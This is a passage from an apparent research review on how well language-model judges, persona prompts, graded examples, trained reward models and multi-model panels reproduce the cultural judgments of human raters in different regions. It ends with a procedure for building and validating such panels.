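| How the prompt presents the false norm | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
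|---|---|---|---|
| As coming from a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| As a plain statement | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| As hearsay | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| Followed by the user's doubt | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

The models often gave correct advice when told only the country, but changed it when the prompt stated a false norm. When the researchers blocked Llama and Gemma from using the false norm internally, most of the correct answers returned, so missing knowledge was not the main cause of the errors.

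A researcher who copies norms from a reference work into a judge's prompt presents them in roughly the way that the models were most likely to accept. Judges may be less compliant, since they often ignored the supplied answers in *Judging Against the Reference*, but models may also be more likely to keep their own answers about facts than about customs. Giving judges deliberately false norms would show which result applies to cultural grading.

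### Graded examples

Graded examples show the judge how local people apply a standard, including in cases that no written norm covers. They take more work to produce than a persona because somebody has to recruit raters and collect their grades.

The best evidence that they work comes from *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi et al., 2026), which tested how well a judge could predict the choices of 32 trained annotators. Each annotator compared pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could choose either response or neither. The researchers put one to eight of a person's earlier choices in the prompt and had the judge predict that person's choices on 60 other pairs. Some prompts also included the person's spoken explanation of each choice, recorded afterward.

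| What the prompt includes | Accuracy, harmlessness | Accuracy, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| The person's choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| The person's choices and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |

These are averages over four models, all now several generations old. The configuration that He and colleagues recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained examples, improved on the same model without examples by 9.9 percentage points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. Accuracy leveled off after about four examples. Explanations took roughly five times as long to collect per item as logs of the annotators' clicks, but the logs often made predictions worse.

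The study also included a control that persona tests need, in which the judges saw examples from other people instead of the person being predicted. Examples from the person being predicted gave better results, by 2.8 percentage points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the judges were learning something about the individual as well as the task.

The judges did not learn much from the examples, though. Always guessing a person's most common choice was about as accurate as the average judge given examples. On pairs where a person disagreed with the majority, the judges predicted that person's choice about 36% of the time. He and colleagues count this as knowledge of the individual because a majority vote would always be wrong on these pairs, but random guessing among three options would be right 33% of the time. People who often disagreed with the majority were the hardest to predict,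 so examples may help least with the raters a default judge represents worst.

He et al. did not compare countries. In VOIR DIRE, giving judges examples without explanations made them more biased, whichever country's raters the examples came from. In *JuICE*, marked-up examples helped judges find more cultural errors but also led to more false alarms.

The choice of examples probably matters too. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that demographic bias can persist when a prompt includes a few randomly chosen examples. According to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), earlier work found that even a few of a person's labels on highly controversial texts can substantially improve predictions. A researcher with room for four examples should therefore probably choose responses that people grade differently,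 such as X's and Y's marriage advice, rather than ones that everybody grades alike.

What people write about themselves may partly substitute for their grades. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) used people's comments about their own lives to predict their verdicts on social norms, and needed only a few comments related to the situation.

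### Training on local grades

Training changes the judge itself, so the prompt no longer has to carry the local standard. The most relevant experiment is Think-as-Locals, from *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. The judge sees a question and two responses, writes criteria suited to the culture and then picks a response. Training rewards it for two things:

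reward = correctness + usefulness of the criteria

Correctness is +1 for the right pick and −1 for the wrong one. The second term measures how much the judge's written criteria raise the probability of the right pick, which discourages criteria that don't affect the verdict.

The method raised the accuracy of a small Qwen judge on the study's own cultural test from 62.6% to 78.8%. Another training method given comparable data reached 75.5%, so most of the gain probably came from training on suitable data and about three points from the new method. The trained judges also responded more to changes in cultural content and less to rephrasing or a missing country name.

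But leading models wrote the test's correct answers from reference material about the right culture, and local people did not choose them. The wrong answers came from models given material about something else. Three annotators checked 200 sets per culture. A judge can therefore improve on this test by getting better at recognizing the reference material's content. Some of that material came from the Cultural Atlas, as it did for Arif and colleagues, so a mistake in the Atlas could appear in both tests.

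Grades from real local people are expensive to collect. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) gathered native speakers' judgments of 31,700 responses, and *MENLO* (2025) used 4,675 pairs of graded responses, about 100 per language, to train judges of native-like quality in 47 languages. *CARE* trained models to answer rather than to grade, and found that a modest number of native judgments helped more than a larger set of generic ones. However, the models that already handled a culture well gained the most. If the same is true of judges, training could widen the gap between well-served and poorly served communities.

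*CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the expense by using language models to simulate local raters. It selects answers that these simulated raters associate strongly with a culture and that differ from other cultures' answers. As few as 200 of these examples improved models' answers to cultural questions. They would be risky training data for a judge, however, because people also associate stereotypes strongly with one culture and not with others.

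Many regional projects still use general-purpose judges, including the studies of Indian languages, Igbo and five African communities described earlier. *WangchanThaiInstruct* (2025) compared three such judges with Thai annotators on 1,200 examples and found only weak correlations. It still used GPT-4.1, which correlated best, because the judges could identify the top-performing models. In *JuICE*, regional models did no better than the best general ones, so building a model for a region doesn't replace training on local grades.

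Some evidence suggests that training on judgments helps with matters of taste. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), reward models correctly predicted which of two pieces of writing people preferred 58.2% of the time, compared with 53.9% for prompted judges and 50% for guessing. The reward models had no special regional training.

### New countries and new raters

Arif and colleagues tested directly whether training carries over to other countries, though again with models that give advice. They trained three models on answers for 67 countries and held out eight. When the models were told only the country, their advice fit the documented norm 4.5 to 11.8 percentage points more often in the training countries and 3.6 to 8.0 points more often in the held-out ones.

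The models can't have learned the held-out countries' customs from this training, so they probably learned to make better use of what they already knew. Training them to reject false norms carried over almost completely, but it also made them follow true norms 5 to 7 points less often than before any training.

A judge trained on local grades also has to work for people whose grades it has never seen. Orlikowski and colleagues trained Llama 3, with the kind of scoring layer that reward models use, on ratings from 2,614 people. Adding demographic details improved predictions for people in the training data, but adding an ID number for each person improved them much more. Neither helped with people outside the training data. The demographic details had mostly helped with people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique, and therefore identified them.

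A judge trained on five Kenyan raters could learn the habits of those five people and appear to have learned Kenyan norms. Testing it on new responses graded by the same five raters would not reveal the difference. The test needs new raters from Kenya, as well as raters from a country left out of training.

### Closer to local raters or only different

Graded examples and training have both brought models' grades closer to those of particular people, on material the models had not seen those people grade (He et al.; Orlikowski et al.). Neither result extends to a country's raters as a group. Lee et al. provide group-level evidence for persona prompts, but only from two countries, ten raters and questions of taste about images. Persona prompts that used demographic profiles often changed a judge's scores without bringing them closer to the group's.

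Giving judges a documented norm has brought them into agreement with people who read the same norm, and culturally targeted training has brought them closer to answers that models wrote from reference material. Neither method has yet been shown to bring judges closer to local raters who grade by their own standards.

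## Panels of judges drawn from several regions

No prompt or training method reliably makes one judge model grade as people in a given country do, so some researchers combine several graders. They may use models from developers in different countries, hoping that the models learned different norms in training. A cheaper option is to run one model several times, each time with a different cultural persona. The most expensive option is to recruit human raters in several regions and use models to help them, for example by marking passages to check.

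Two proposals made the word "jury" common in this field. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning in 2022 for tasks on which people disagree, such as labeling toxic comments. Their system learned to predict how individual raters would label a comment. The user decided who sat on the jury, for instance how many women, and the system combined the predicted votes. In 2024 Pat Verga and colleagues proposed the Panel of LLM Evaluators, which combines scores from several families of models. Kapuriya, Hatami and Buitelaar explain in *A Progressive Evaluation Framework for Multicultural Analysis of Story Visualization* (2025) that the panel was meant to reduce the bias of a single judge. Unlike jury learning, a panel of models doesn't make the user choose whose views count unless somebody checks whose judgments each model's scores match.

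### LLM-GLOBE's jury

*LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used a panel of judges from two countries. It asked four American and four Chinese models 900 questions each, such as whether employees should get bonuses by merit or in equal amounts. The panel scored every answer from 1 to 7 on one of the nine GLOBE value dimensions, such as performance orientation or in-group collectivism (pride in and loyalty to one's family or organization). The scores describe the values in an answer, so a high score does not mean a better answer.

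Four models served as jurors. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus received instructions in English, while Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-72b received them in Chinese. The questions and answers stayed in their original language, so all four jurors read the Chinese models' answers in Chinese.

A group of English and Chinese speakers also scored 216 of the answers and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers used 144 of these to fit a regression that combines the jurors' scores:

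score = 0.619 × GPT-4 + 0.433 × Claude − 0.016 × Ernie + 0.014 × Qwen − 0.372 × Chinese + constant

The variable "Chinese" is 1 for an answer in Chinese and 0 for one in English. The two American models in effect decide the result. If GPT-4's score rises from 1 to 7, the final score rises by 3.7 points, while the same increase in Ernie's score lowers it by 0.1.

On the other 72 answers, the combined score differed from the human score by 0.64 points on average and accounted for 88% of the variance. That is good agreement, but the test is lenient. The researchers randomly split 216 answers to only 27 questions, so nearly every test answer shares its question with an answer in the training set.

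The language term affects the study's main comparison, between American and Chinese models. It puts an answer in Chinese 0.372 points below an English answer with the same juror scores. On performance orientation, the American models averaged 4.53 and the Chinese models 4.37. Without the language term, and with the other weights unchanged, the Chinese average would be 4.74, higher than the American one. The 0.35-point gap on assertiveness would also almost disappear.

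The adjustment may be justified, since judges can be more generous in one language than in another. But it is based on roughly 70 Chinese answers and applies equally to all nine dimensions. If different people scored the English and Chinese answers, it could also reflect differences between those people.

### Why a weight near zero doesn't mean poor judgment

A regression weight measures what a juror adds once the other jurors' scores are known, and jurors who read the same answers with the same rubric usually give similar scores. The weights for Ernie and Qwen therefore don't show that they judged badly.

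Take just two jurors, with invented figures. GPT-4's scores correlate at 0.90 with the human scores, Ernie's correlate at 0.873, and the two jurors' scores correlate with each other at 0.97. If all the scores have the same spread, Ernie's weight is

(0.873 − 0.90 × 0.97) / (1 − 0.97²) = 0

and GPT-4's is 0.90. Ernie is almost as accurate but gets no say, because GPT-4's scores already contain everything useful in its own. If the two accuracy figures were swapped, Ernie would get all the weight and GPT-4 none.

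Overlap also makes the weights less certain. If the other three jurors' scores predict 90% of the variance in Ernie's, the standard error of Ernie's weight is √(1 / (1 − 0.9)) = 3.2 times what it would be if the jurors' scores were unrelated. The sample was already small, and several answers to the same question provide less information than answers to different questions.

The human scores came from one group that agreed on a single score for each answer, so the regression gives more weight to jurors that match the group's scores. If the Chinese speakers read some answers differently but gave way in the discussion, the regression would have given less weight to jurors that shared their initial reading. Comparing each juror's scores with those that the Chinese speakers and the English speakers each gave before the discussion would show whether this happened.

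### A vote among personas

*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, January 2026) uses one model, GPT-4o, to play several personas that judge answers to everyday questions about matters such as food or etiquette. Each persona labels an answer as having no cultural bias or as leaning Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern or some other way. The most common label wins, and "no bias" wins any tie it is part of.

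They wanted the judges to vote because individual judges disagreed so much. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's English answers that each judge labeled "no bias". The last column covers answers that GPT-4o produced through a debate among personas.

| Judge | Direct answers | Answers after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4 9B | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 94% |
| Qwen 32B | 51% | 77% |
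| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 21% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 17% |
| Llama 70B | 10% | 11% |
| Average of the eight | 48% | 58% |
| Persona vote (GPT-4o) | 69% | 86% |

The judges' results range from 10% to 99% on the same answers, which is good evidence against trusting any one of them. The persona vote does not solve this problem because every vote comes from GPT-4o, so Llama's and Mistral's much stricter reading of "bias" has no influence on it. Only human raters could show whether 69% is closer to the truth than 10% or 99%.

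The voting rule also favors "no bias". Suppose two of five personas see no bias, one sees a Western lean, one an East Asian lean and one an African lean. "No bias" wins with two votes, although three personas found a bias. Voting first on whether there is a lean, and then on its direction, would avoid this.

In the debate, five personas answer the question, read each other's answers and revise their own toward common ground. The model then writes a summary in a separate call. The personas include a 29-year-old urban planner in Amsterdam, representing the West, and a 30-year-old health worker in Nairobi, representing Africa. In a follow-up experiment with Qwen 32B as the judge, the "no bias" rate was 53% after one round, 80% after two and 64% after three. The researchers suggest that the third round removes useful detail. Each rate comes from one run on 100 questions, so the exact figures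 are uncertain.

The effect of the debate depends on the judge. GPT-4o's rate rose by 34 points, DeepSeek-R1's fell by 9, and three others hardly changed. Tan, Jiang and colleagues used debate to write answers. A debate among judges would have an extra drawback, because judges that have read each other's verdicts no longer provide independent evidence, so their agreement means less.

An answer with no cultural lean may also suit nobody. The woman in the marriage example could be told to "communicate openly with everyone involved", which favors neither her choice nor her parents' and helps her very little. Karinshak and colleagues make a similar objection to neutrality as a goal, and Tan, Jiang and colleagues don't claim that neutrality is always best.

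### Two panels compared with people

Kapuriya and colleagues used three judges that can interpret images: Gemini Pro 2.0, Qwen2.5-VL and Maya, a multilingual model. The judges rated illustrated stories from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including cultural appropriateness, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Nine native speakers, three each for English, Hindi and Chinese, rated a smaller sample.

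The jury gave higher average scores than people did for all three image generators that both groups rated, in both story collections and all three languages. The 18 gaps range from 0.8 to 1.5 points. For one generator's Hindi versions of *Flintstones* stories, people gave an average of 2.2 and the jury gave 3.7. The native speakers agreed poorly with each other on cultural appropriateness (weighted kappa 0.16 to 0.26). This limits how well any jury could match their ratings on individual stories, but it doesn't explain why the jury's averages were about a point higher in every comparison.

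Maya gave the highest scores for cultural appropriateness when the prompt was detailed. More detailed prompts lowered Gemini's and Qwen's scores but barely changed Maya's. The researchers still chose the mean over the median because they wanted to keep each model's perspective. If Maya scores a story 1.5 points too high, the mean rises by 0.5, while the median may not change. The mean would be better if Maya's higher scores reflected something the other two models missed, but Maya's insensitivity to the extra cultural criteria suggests they don't.

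The most thorough test of panels comes from Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CultureConverse*, which simulates conversations between an AI assistant and users from ten East and Southeast Asian regions. In one, a Malaysian Chinese father is arranging a tea ceremony at a hotel. The judge also sees the success criteria and taboos, which are hidden from the assistant. Forty-two raters matched by region and language graded 1,250 conversations, with three ratings each. The researchers then compared 11 judge models, and all 165 possible panels of three, with the raters' consensus on a five-point scale:

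| | MAE | Within one point of the consensus | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.581 | 90.1% | −0.126 |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 0.682 | 83.0% | −0.025 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.703 | 81.1% | −0.224 |
| Panel of these three | 0.540 | 86.4% | −0.125 |

The panel with the lowest error had an error only 7% lower than that of GPT-5 mini alone, and it came within one point of the consensus less often. The 7% is probably an overestimate, because the researchers picked the best of 165 panels using the same conversations on which they measured its error.

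The panel did not help more because all 11 judges scored lower than people on average, by between 0.025 and 1.095 points, as the bias column shows. The panel's bias is exactly the average of its members' biases, so no average of these judges could have removed the shared strictness.

*CultureConverse* therefore uses GPT-5 mini alone. That is reasonable on these figures, but the overall bias averages over regional differences. GPT-5 mini scored 0.09 points above the raters in Japan and 0.45 below them in Vietnam. It also ranked first among the 18 assistants it judged. People graded only conversations in which GPT-5 mini played the assistant, so their ratings can't be used to test whether it favors itself over other models. Adding judges from other companies could reduce the effect of any such preference, even if it left the MAE unchanged.

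### What averaging can remove

Suppose each of *n* judges differs from the raters by a shared bias *b* plus an error that varies from response to response. The errors have variance *v*, and any two judges' errors have correlation *r*. The panel's average still has a bias of *b* because every judge shares it.

The varying errors do shrink. Their average has *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, all divided by *n*²:

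variance = [nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Independent judges would have a variance of *v* divided by their number, so the panel is worth

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Four judges whose errors correlate at 0.7 are worth 4 / 3.1 = 1.3. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / *r*, which is 1.4 here.

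Two recent papers measured this correlation:

| | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Limit with more such judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 4 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | 0.206 | 3.51 | 4.9 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. Many of these failures came from a shared tendency to answer "contradiction" too often.

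The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* chose the better of two responses. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not account for the errors they shared, although model family mattered on one other dataset. The paper warns against counting every vote as separate evidence. A researcher who did so with these ten judges would report a margin of error that, by the formula, should be √(10 / 3.51) = 1.7 times as wide.

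Neither task was cultural, so the correlation between judges' errors could be higher or lower on cultural grading. The *CultureConverse* results are roughly consistent with a correlation of 0.5. The panel members' errors averaged 0.655, and a panel of three judges with that correlation would have an error of about 0.655 × √(2/3) = 0.53, close to the observed 0.54. Part of that correlation comes from noise in the human consensus, which affects every judge's measured error. The two judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors, and the three in *XL-SafetyBench* agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with people.

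### The effective number depends on the raters

A panel's effective number of judges can be high against one reference pool and low against another. Suppose four judges all reproduce American raters' scores with independent random errors. Measured against American raters, the panel has an effective number of four.

Measured against Indian raters, every judge's error also includes the gap between the American and Indian scores for that response. If the gap has variance *G* and the random errors have variance *N*, the judges' errors correlate at

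r = G / (G + N)

With *G* at 0.7 and *N* at 0.3, the correlation is 0.7, and the four judges provide about as much information as 1.3 independent judges. A researcher who measured independence using only American raters would greatly overestimate how much information the panel provides for India.

The effective number also leaves out any constant bias, because such a bias doesn't change a correlation. All five judges that Ochieng and colleagues tested, from both American and Chinese developers, scored the Xichangana stories far too high. Any ordinary average of the five would therefore also be far too high, however independent their remaining errors were. For AmaXhosa, none of the five judges' correlations with the raters stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so a panel of these models would have had no member whose scores clearly tracked AmaXhosa opinion.

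### When judges disagree too much

Judges that give very different scores are not necessarily useful to a panel. In a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges answer yes-or-no questions about responses in six languages. For violent and other overtly harmful requests, the judges agreed closely on whether a response was a refusal (Krippendorff's alpha 0.89 to 0.93), but their agreement on whether it was culturally sensitive was no better than chance (alpha −0.04 to 0.03).

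The judges gave the same answer about cultural sensitivity 85% to 94% of the time on requests for advice in fields such as finance, but alpha was only 0.10 to 0.25 because nearly all the responses received the same label.

The researchers read some of the explanations that one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave for its verdicts. These used "cultural sensitivity" sometimes to mean that a response mentioned local details and sometimes to mean that it avoided stereotypes. If judges differ from one another in the same way, averaging their scores combines measurements of different things, and a clearer rubric would help more than adding a seventh judge.

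Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest considering agreement between judges when choosing a jury. This would filter out judges that misapply the rubric, but it could also filter out the only judge that accounts for a local norm. Agreement between models can't distinguish these cases, and the study had no human labels to tell them apart.

### Human panels with models assisting

Human raters from several regions are the only panel members whose connection to a region doesn't depend on a model's training, but they are expensive. If 11 raters in each of five regions each grade the same 200 responses, the study has to pay for 11,000 grades.

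The results of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* suggest that letting models grade everything and asking people only about the responses on which the models disagree would be a poor way to save money. The judges were all correct on 290 items and all wrong on 51. On the remaining 660 or so, some were right and others wrong. People would have to check all of those, and could still miss up to 51 errors on which the models agreed.

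Judges may share errors more often in the languages where cultural grading most needs human raters. *JuICE* cites evidence that judges often default to middling scores in languages with little training text. A panel of such judges would agree, so its verdicts would never be sent to a human rater. Researchers should therefore also send human raters a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, with a larger share from these languages.

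Models can also suggest errors for people to confirm, as in *JuICE*. People should first mark the responses on their own, as its annotators did, so that the suggestions don't influence what they notice.

### Five ways to combine the same grades

Suppose that people in region A would give Model X's marriage advice a 5 and people in region B would give it a 1. Five judges grade it, and each reproduces one region's score perfectly. The table shows the result for two panels:

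| Rule | Three judges match A, two match B | Two judges match A, three match B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Majority vote (4 or more passes) | Pass | Fail |
| Weights fitted to raters in A | 5 | 5 |
| Veto (any score below 3 fails) | Fail | Fail |
| Separate regional scores | A: 5, B: 1 | A: 5, B: 1 |

The mean doesn't match anyone's opinion of this response. Half the intended users may love it and the other half reject it, yet it scores nearly the same as a bland response that everyone rates 3.

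Fitted weights depend on whose ratings the regression uses, even though coming from a regression makes them look objective. Weights fitted to region B's raters would give a 1. In *LLM-GLOBE*, the raters decided what the regression would fit when they agreed on one score per answer.

A veto protects region B however small its share of the panel. A veto makes sense for serious harm, such as advice that could get someone arrested, but it rejects too many responses that give ordinary advice. If each of five regional judges wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable responses, and their errors are independent, at least one judge will reject about 41% of acceptable responses (1 − 0.9⁵). A veto also favors vague answers that offend nobody.

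The result of a majority vote depends on the panel's membership. Suppose a panel has one judge each for the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, India and Indonesia. The first three approve a response and the other two reject it, so it passes 3 to 2. If the researcher gives the first three countries a single shared seat, the response fails 2 to 1, even though the verdict for each country is the same.

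Tan, Jiang and colleagues made a similar choice in their debate, with one persona for all of Africa and separate personas for East Asia, South Asia and the Middle East. *CultureConverse* gives equal weight to 58 subgroups, which deliberately increases the influence of small communities, and leaves open whether weighting by population would be better.

Choosing judges by where their developers are based is harder to defend. Chinese models gave survey answers closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's, so on a panel of two American and two Chinese models, all four may judge from an American perspective. Each region should be represented by a judge whose ratings have matched those of raters from that region.

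### One score or several

Researchers and companies have good reasons to want a single score. The training method described earlier needs one number for each response, and a company that can deploy only one model has to choose somehow. Regional scores from a few raters are noisy. They are also averages. A score for Kenya would combine the judgments of Luo and Kikuyu readers, and a score for either group would combine the judgments of people who disagree, so a researcher has to stop subdividing at some point.

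A single score lets gains in one region offset failures in another. Suppose Model P averages 4.5 in each of four regions and 2.0 in a fifth, while Model Q averages 3.9 in all five. P ranks first with an overall average of 4.0, although Q would serve people in the fifth region much better. They couldn't learn this from a leaderboard that shows only the overall averages.

Lee and colleagues argue that an evaluation that looks culturally neutral relies on assumptions that are not visible in either the judge or the metric. Publishing the weights behind a single score reveals at least some of these assumptions. If the regional scores are also available, readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own, which they could not do from the average alone because the regional scores cannot be recovered from it.

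The best default is therefore to publish regional scores and calculate a single score from them when a decision requires one. Even training doesn't always require a compromise between regions. If a prompt names the user's country, the reward can come from judges validated with raters in that country.

### Building and checking a panel

The evidence supports the following procedure for a researcher who wants to grade advice for users in several regions:

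1. Before collecting any scores, decide which regions count, how much weight each one gets and what would justify a veto. Afterward it is too easy to choose the rule that favors a particular model.
2. Recruit raters in every region and have them all grade a common set of responses. About 11 per region is a reasonable starting point if individual differences are as large as in the offensiveness ratings described earlier. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* advises researchers to document how they selected raters, including language skills, expertise, pay and conflicts of interest. Keep each person's grades from before any discussion.
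3. Compare every candidate judge with each region's raters separately. Report the average bias as well as the correlation, because a panel's average keeps any bias its members share.
4. Calculate the correlation between the judges' errors for each region, and from it the effective number. Choose judges that are accurate for a region and make different mistakes there, wherever their developers are based. If no candidate follows a region's raters, use human raters for that region.
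5. Test the combined score on new questions and, if possible, new raters. Compare it with the best single judge and with a plain average. If the panel doesn't beat the single judge by more than chance would allow, the extra models are adding cost and little else.
6. Remove each judge in turn, then each region, and check whether the ranking of the tested models changes. If one removal changes which model comes first, report that along with the ranking.
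7. Once the panel is in use, have people check a random sample of its unanimous verdicts as well as the disputed ones, and repeat the comparison with raters whenever a judge model is replaced.
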